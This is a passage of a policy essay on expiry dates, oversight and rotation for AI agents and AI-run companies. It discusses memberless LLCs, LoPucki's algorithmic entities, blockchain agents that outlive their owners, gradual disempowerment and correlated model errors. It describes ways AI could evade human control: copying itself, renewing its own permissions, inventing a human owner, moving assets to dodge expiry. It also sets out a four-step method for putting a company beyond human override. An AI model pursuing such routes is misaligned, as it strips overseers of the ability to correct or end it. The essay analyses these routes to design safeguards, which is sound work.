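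Surapani and colleagues give another reason for an outside check. Developers train agents to score well on measurable goals, which can differ from what people wanted, so an agent's own judgment is an unreliable guide to what it may do. Kaul and colleagues add that an outside check protects nothing if the agent can reach the bank by another route. An agent should also be unable to renew its own delegation or change the clock. The people who run the checking system can do both, so a company should log every extension and require a second person to approve it.

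Deleting an AI agent leaves any copies running, a problem that term limits for people don't have. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data center. Expiring credentials work better than deletion here. If every copy uses the same token to access a bank, they all lose that access when the token expires, though they can still do anything that requires no permission. Expiry dates also miss agents that employees set up without telling anyone, because nobody has recorded them or given them an end date.

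Automatic expiry can also do harm when other systems depend on what has expired. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software accidentally cut off mobile data for up to 32 million people in Britain for most of a day. Legislators usually hear from a program's beneficiaries before it lapses, but software that relies on an agent may give no sign of it until the agent stops.

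Well before a system's expiry date, engineers can find many of these connections by switching it off for a few minutes and seeing what breaks. They also need to decide in advance what happens if nobody renews the system. A payment agent can stop until the next morning. If an agent controls a hospital's ventilation, its authority should pass at the deadline to a simpler program or a person on duty.

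## Ending an organization run by AI

An expiry date on an AI agent's permissions works only if someone other than the agent decides whether to renew them. In an organization where AI systems make the ordinary decisions instead of people, the program that requests a permission and the program that grants it may be copies of the same model. Company law adds a difficulty, because a company keeps its legal rights no matter who or what makes its decisions.

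### How a company could lose its people

An organization could gradually come to be run by AI. The owner of an online shop might let AI systems handle orders, then prices, then hiring, and keep signing whatever they propose. If she dies and the systems can still pay the bills, customers may not notice any change.

A founder could also do it on purpose. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners, called members, are not personally responsible for its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement sets an LLC's internal rules, and the law gives founders great freedom in writing it.

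*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out a four-step method for putting an LLC under a program's control. The founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides. She transfers the equipment and software rights to the LLC. Then she resigns as a member, which leaves nobody inside the company with the power to overrule the program.

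The program that runs an organization doesn't have to be advanced. One of Bayern's examples is a network of vending machines whose software pays people to install and restock them. The software would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

If the law requires an LLC to have members, the founder can create two LLCs and, before leaving, make each the sole member of the other. Or she can recruit human members and make them powerless. In Bayern's extreme example, 1,000 strangers each take a small payment to join, any change needs 990 votes, and 20 of the members have agreed in advance to vote no. Reyes (2021) reports in *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* that several states changed their business laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

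### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) treated Bayern's idea as a serious danger. In LoPucki's strict sense, an algorithmic entity is run entirely by a program that no human can any longer modify. A donor might set one up, for example, because they trust a program to follow instructions more faithfully than a foundation's trustees would, and a terrorist might want a fundraiser that nobody could arrest. LoPucki expected these entities to do best in crime, where having no body to imprison is the greatest advantage. A company would give the program a legal identity, so people could trade with it without knowing it was a program.

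LoPucki's evidence about secrecy is strong. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human and its annual report to name at least one. LoPucki filed a 2016 report for a test corporation without naming a director, and the state accepted the payment and still listed the company as in good standing in August 2017. In a larger test, researchers led by J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms that set up companies for clients, in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents.

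The prediction about crime is more speculative. LoPucki gave no real example of an algorithmic entity that had committed a crime, and the anonymous companies in these tests were useful mainly to people with something to hide.

LoPucki wrote that governments would have to regulate how developers program advanced AI, ban algorithms from controlling companies, make every company reveal the people who ultimately own it, and trace international payments as they happen. LoPucki doubted that governments would do so, because they compete for the fees and taxes that companies pay, which made up 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004.

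This pessimism has proved fairly accurate. LoPucki cited an estimate that an ownership disclosure bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners.

### Would courts allow it?

The main legal objections to an LLC with no members come from Scherer's *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when it has no members. He reads the statutes' references to members and managers as a sign that legislators expected people to be in charge, and thinks courts would reject any other result as absurd.

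Bayern answers that a definition does not override the rules that follow it, and that some of those rules clearly allow companies without members. Virginia lets founders create an LLC before it has any members, and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member who leaves. Bayern also thinks the question would reach a court too late. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbors find out eight months later that a robot controls the company, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbors have suffered no obvious legal wrong, and a judge who dissolved the company would have to decide who gets the house.

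Scherer better explains what legislators probably had in mind, but adopting his view would achieve little, because a company with one powerless human member would satisfy his definition and the program would still control it. Bayern adds that only one state's courts need to accept the method, because other states generally leave a company's internal rules to the state that chartered it. Founders could charter their company in that state, as wealthy families set up perpetual trusts in states that allow them.

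Bayern and LoPucki also disagreed about how easily legislators could fix the problem. Bayern said in an early article, which LoPucki quotes, that legislators could "easily amend" the LLC laws. LoPucki replied that founders would buy their companies from another government. In an article for Oxford University's law blog, Bayern (2019) came closer to LoPucki's view, writing that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" would prevent such companies.

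### Expiry rules already in law

Several existing laws end companies that have lost their members, stopped operating or lost human control. They work well for a company that everyone has abandoned, but an AI that keeps the company active and files its papers on time could prevent most of them from ending it.

| Rule | Abandoned company | Active company whose AI files its papers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform LLC act: 90 days without a member | Must close | Continues if another company is a member |
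| Uniform LLC act: dissolution by state officials | Closes once they act on missed filings | Continues while its fees and filings are up to date |
| Wyoming: a year without any decision or action | Must close | Continues if it acts once a year |
| Wyoming: no human in control | Must close | Must close, but someone has to discover and prove it |
| State bans on AI personhood | No effect | No effect |

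The uniform act is a model law that many states have adopted with small changes. Iowa Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2026), one state's current version, requires an LLC to dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member, unless the people entitled to most of its payouts agree on a new member and that member joins in time. Utah Code's *Events causing dissolution* (2024) has the same 90-day period. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can change. Dissolution begins a period of paying debts and selling assets that can last for years, and Bayern thinks a program could direct that too.

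Under one section of Iowa law, a court can dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful or impossible to carry on, but only if a member applies. A company without independent human members has nobody to do so. State officials can dissolve an LLC themselves, typically because it has not paid its fees, filed its reports or kept a local agent to receive legal papers, but software handles these routine tasks well.

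In Wyoming, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is legally a kind of LLC, subject to special state rules. A DAO's members typically vote online, and its own rules run partly as programs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Under Wyoming Statutes' *Dissolution* (2026), a DAO must close if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year. An AI could therefore keep one open by making a single payment each year.

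Wyoming also requires a DAO to dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human being. But the dissolution section does not define control or require anyone to check for it. A person who holds a password but has never used it might count as being in control. The state could require a named person to prove control once a year by stopping the organization's payments for an hour and restarting them, and penalize false reports.

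The rule is also easy to avoid, because it covers only companies that choose DAO status, not ordinary Wyoming LLCs. An ordinary LLC can move to another jurisdiction if its members vote to and it pays a special $60 charge on top of the usual fees, according to Wyoming Statutes' *Corporations, Partnerships and Associations*. The same law also allows a "statutory foundation", which lasts forever unless its founding document says otherwise.

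### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* describes them as binding on every government body in those states. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in April 2026, by 26 to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, and sent it to the governor, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House approved a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March.

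These laws would not stop Bayern's LLC, because the state recognizes the company as a person and the software only makes its decisions. An Ohio bill comes closer, because it would also bar AI systems from being managers or owning property, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*. But in Bayern's design the LLC owns the property, and the program acts through the operating agreement without being named manager. A legislature that wants people in charge would do better to require a human who can overrule the software than to limit the software's legal status.

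The bans are also meant to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. That is reasonable, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) points out that none of the laws and bills it examined, in nine states, has an expiry date or provides for a review of the science. It suggests a ten-year sunset clause, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the scientific understanding of AI has materially changed. Either would keep companies liable in the meantime. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

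### Agents that outlive their owners

Some AI agents can run without a company. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, runs agents on a blockchain, using protected hardware that can hide an agent's passwords even from the person who started the agent. The agents have their own digital wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their computing, and create successor agents. Some lines have died out. Others have survived, and their descendants behave differently from one another.

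Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, ask what happens when the owner of such an agent dies. The blockchain does not register the death, so the agent keeps trading. Running out of money freezes the agent but does not end it, because anyone can restart it by sending funds, even decades later.

Their work is speculative design, not an experiment. It imagines a future product in detail to expose its problems. They wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. For three rounds, they alternated between improving the rule and attacking it, with language models helping on both sides.

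| Stage | Side | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposal | Whoever holds an agent's digital key owns it and collects its profits |
| 2 | Attack | The owner dies or loses the key, and the agent carries on |
| 3 | Proposal | Every agent must have a human owner and heir, and a registry of deaths triggers the handover |
| 4 | Attack | People falsify or suppress death records, or gain a motive to harm an owner |
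| 5 | Proposal | Several independent witnesses must confirm a death, and the owner has time to object |
| 6 | Attack | An agent invents a human owner with convincing documents and in effect inherits itself |

In the third stage, if an agent's heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on who receives it. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs. Texas law similarly names a recipient for the property of every agency that expires. The procedure works only for agents that follow the standard, and nobody can force an agent on an open blockchain to adopt it.

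Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest never settles, since each stronger identity check makes a false identity more valuable. This result comes partly from the design of the game, in which the attackers moved last and faced no penalty for failed attempts. A real forger risks prison and has to fool several institutions at once. Passports are imperfect too, and they still stop many people. The exercise is better evidence that a human-owner rule would break at the point where somebody confirms that the owner exists. A registrar could insist on meeting the owner in person and watching her stop the agent.

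They also note that outsiders can restrict an agent they cannot shut down. Exchanges can refuse to trade its tokens, and companies that issue stablecoins (digital coins tied to an ordinary currency) can freeze those the agent holds. The agent might continue to exist, but buying anything would be harder.

### When nobody can resign

Many older checks depend on people inside an institution who can refuse to cooperate. A president needs soldiers and officials, and several presidents who tried to overstay their terms gave up when protests turned their own supporters against them. Companies likewise depend on workers, who can strike, quit or tell the police what they have seen.

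Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Voting and consumer choice give people direct influence, but governments also need their taxes and obedience, and firms need their labor. If AI systems gradually replace that labor, institutions lose a practical reason to keep people satisfied. This can happen without any AI rebelling, because each firm and government adopts AI to keep up with its rivals. Those that profit from AI can then use the money to shape laws and public opinion in their favor. The loss of influence could become permanent, because people would no longer have the means to reverse it.

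An organization run by AI loses the safeguard of having many employees who might each report a crime. Suppose 300 employees learn of a crime, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If 300 copies of one model do the same work and respond alike to the same facts, the chance stays near 1%. Real employees are not independent either, since they fear for their jobs and watch what their colleagues do, but they differ far more than copies do. A developer could train a model to report crimes more reliably than people would, but reporting would then depend on that developer's choices rather than on the separate judgments of 300 people.

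People would keep their votes and shares, but these may not be enough to let them direct governments and firms that no longer need their work. Retired people have great political influence in many democracies without doing paid work, but those states still need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Nobody knows how long states would respect voting rights if they didn't need people for these roles. Shareholders' rights, too, are only as secure as the courts that enforce them.

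Critics can also point out that being needed has often failed to protect people. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved. Labor gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold it, so laws and organization matter as well as economic need.

The most hopeful reply is that well-designed AI would serve the people it works for, warn them when their interests are at risk and help them organize. This would help a great deal, but institutions would still compete with each other. For example, a faithful AI adviser might correctly tell a firm's owner that she will go bankrupt unless she replaces her staff.

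The argument is a forecast based on reasoning and history, and how far it comes true depends on how completely AI replaces human work. An institution's designer can prepare without knowing how far that will go. If an organization has no employees who could refuse, the law should enable outsiders it still depends on to refuse, such as its bank, its computing provider and its human contractors. They need a legal right to stop service when they suspect a crime, protection from being sued for doing so, and someone to report to.

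### What the older checks would require

An expiry date for an AI-run organization needs a human who must request renewal and who is personally penalized if the request is false. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work well on AI agents, which act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people often cannot interpret. A fine on the company may not deter the AI running it as it would a manager with a career to lose. Blycha and colleagues propose registering every AI system to an identified legal person, with a registry that could record and revoke the authority that person grants. Companies are legal persons too, so a drafter should require the chain of responsibility to end with a human.

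The expiry date also has to cut off the services the organization needs to operate. If its registration lapses but its bank and computing provider are not told, the software will keep working. The registrar should notify both, and the law should require them to stop service by a set date. Cutting off new income may not be enough. A company that spends $50,000 a month on computing and has paid $1 million in advance can run for another 20 months. A court may therefore have to freeze the prepaid account as well, and appoint a person to pay creditors and keep any essential service going.

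The organization could avoid its expiry date by moving its money, software and contracts to a new company beforehand. As Bayern observed, an algorithm that controls one entity can form others and put other programs in charge of them. The law should block such transfers for several months before a renewal decision unless an outside official approves them. It should also treat any company that receives most of the organization's assets or its software as a continuation of the organization, with the same expiry date and debts.

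An AI-run company that is refused a new charter could seek one abroad, much as the Second Bank of the United States obtained a charter from Pennsylvania when its federal one was not renewed. A government can limit this by making renewal a condition of something only it controls, such as the right to hold accounts in its banks or sell to its residents, and by applying the condition to foreign companies too. The renewing body should take its evidence from customers, creditors and independent engineers, because the company's AI could easily produce an excellent self-evaluation.

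Limits on property matter more for an owner that never dies and has no heirs to divide its wealth. A legislature could cap what an AI-run organization may hold, or require it to pay out a share each year to people it does not control. The cap would have to cover everything under common control, since 50 companies that each stay under $10 million can together hold almost $500 million. Enforcing it would therefore require companies to disclose who controls them. Banks and registrars would also need the power to refuse further purchases once a group reached its cap.

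Breaking up an AI-run company could create several companies that behave as one. Standard Oil's successors at first had the same shareholders, but they had different managers. If copies of one model run all the new companies, they may set the same prices without communicating, and a court would find no illegal agreement. An effective breakup order would give each company its own human owners and a model from a different developer, and would stop the companies from sharing data and instructions. It would also ban them from merging again or handing their decisions to a common AI service.

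### The problem with rotation

Rotation is the hardest check to apply. A new president has a different character and different friends, and even presidents who chose their own successors often lost control of them. But a new AI model may come from the same developer, learn from much of the same data and inherit its predecessor's instructions and stored notes, in which case replacing the model changes little.

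Even a model from another developer may be less different than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong on one set of test questions. Models from the same developer tended to make similar errors, but so did the most accurate models from different developers.

An outgoing model can also influence its replacement if the replacement is trained on its output. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, although the numbers never mentioned them. This happened when both models started from the same underlying model, but generally not when they started from different ones. Filtering an outgoing model's output for suspicious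 content would therefore be a weak safeguard.

To make rotation worthwhile, an outsider should choose the replacement, and the old model should have no part in selecting, training or instructing it. The replacement should come from a different model family where possible. Someone should also review the instructions, notes and contracts it will inherit, because these can keep an old policy in place whichever model is running. As with any change of model, an accountable human should decide again what the new model may do, and the bank and computing provider should refuse requests that use the old permissions.

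Before replacing the model, a company can test how much the change will matter by giving the new model 100 past cases in which customers, auditors or courts criticized the decision, without showing it the original decisions. If the new model makes the same decision in 95 of them, replacing the old one will not solve the problem, and the owner should look at the instructions or the organization's purpose. If few decisions match, that shows only that the new model is different, so people who know the business still have to judge whether its decisions are better.
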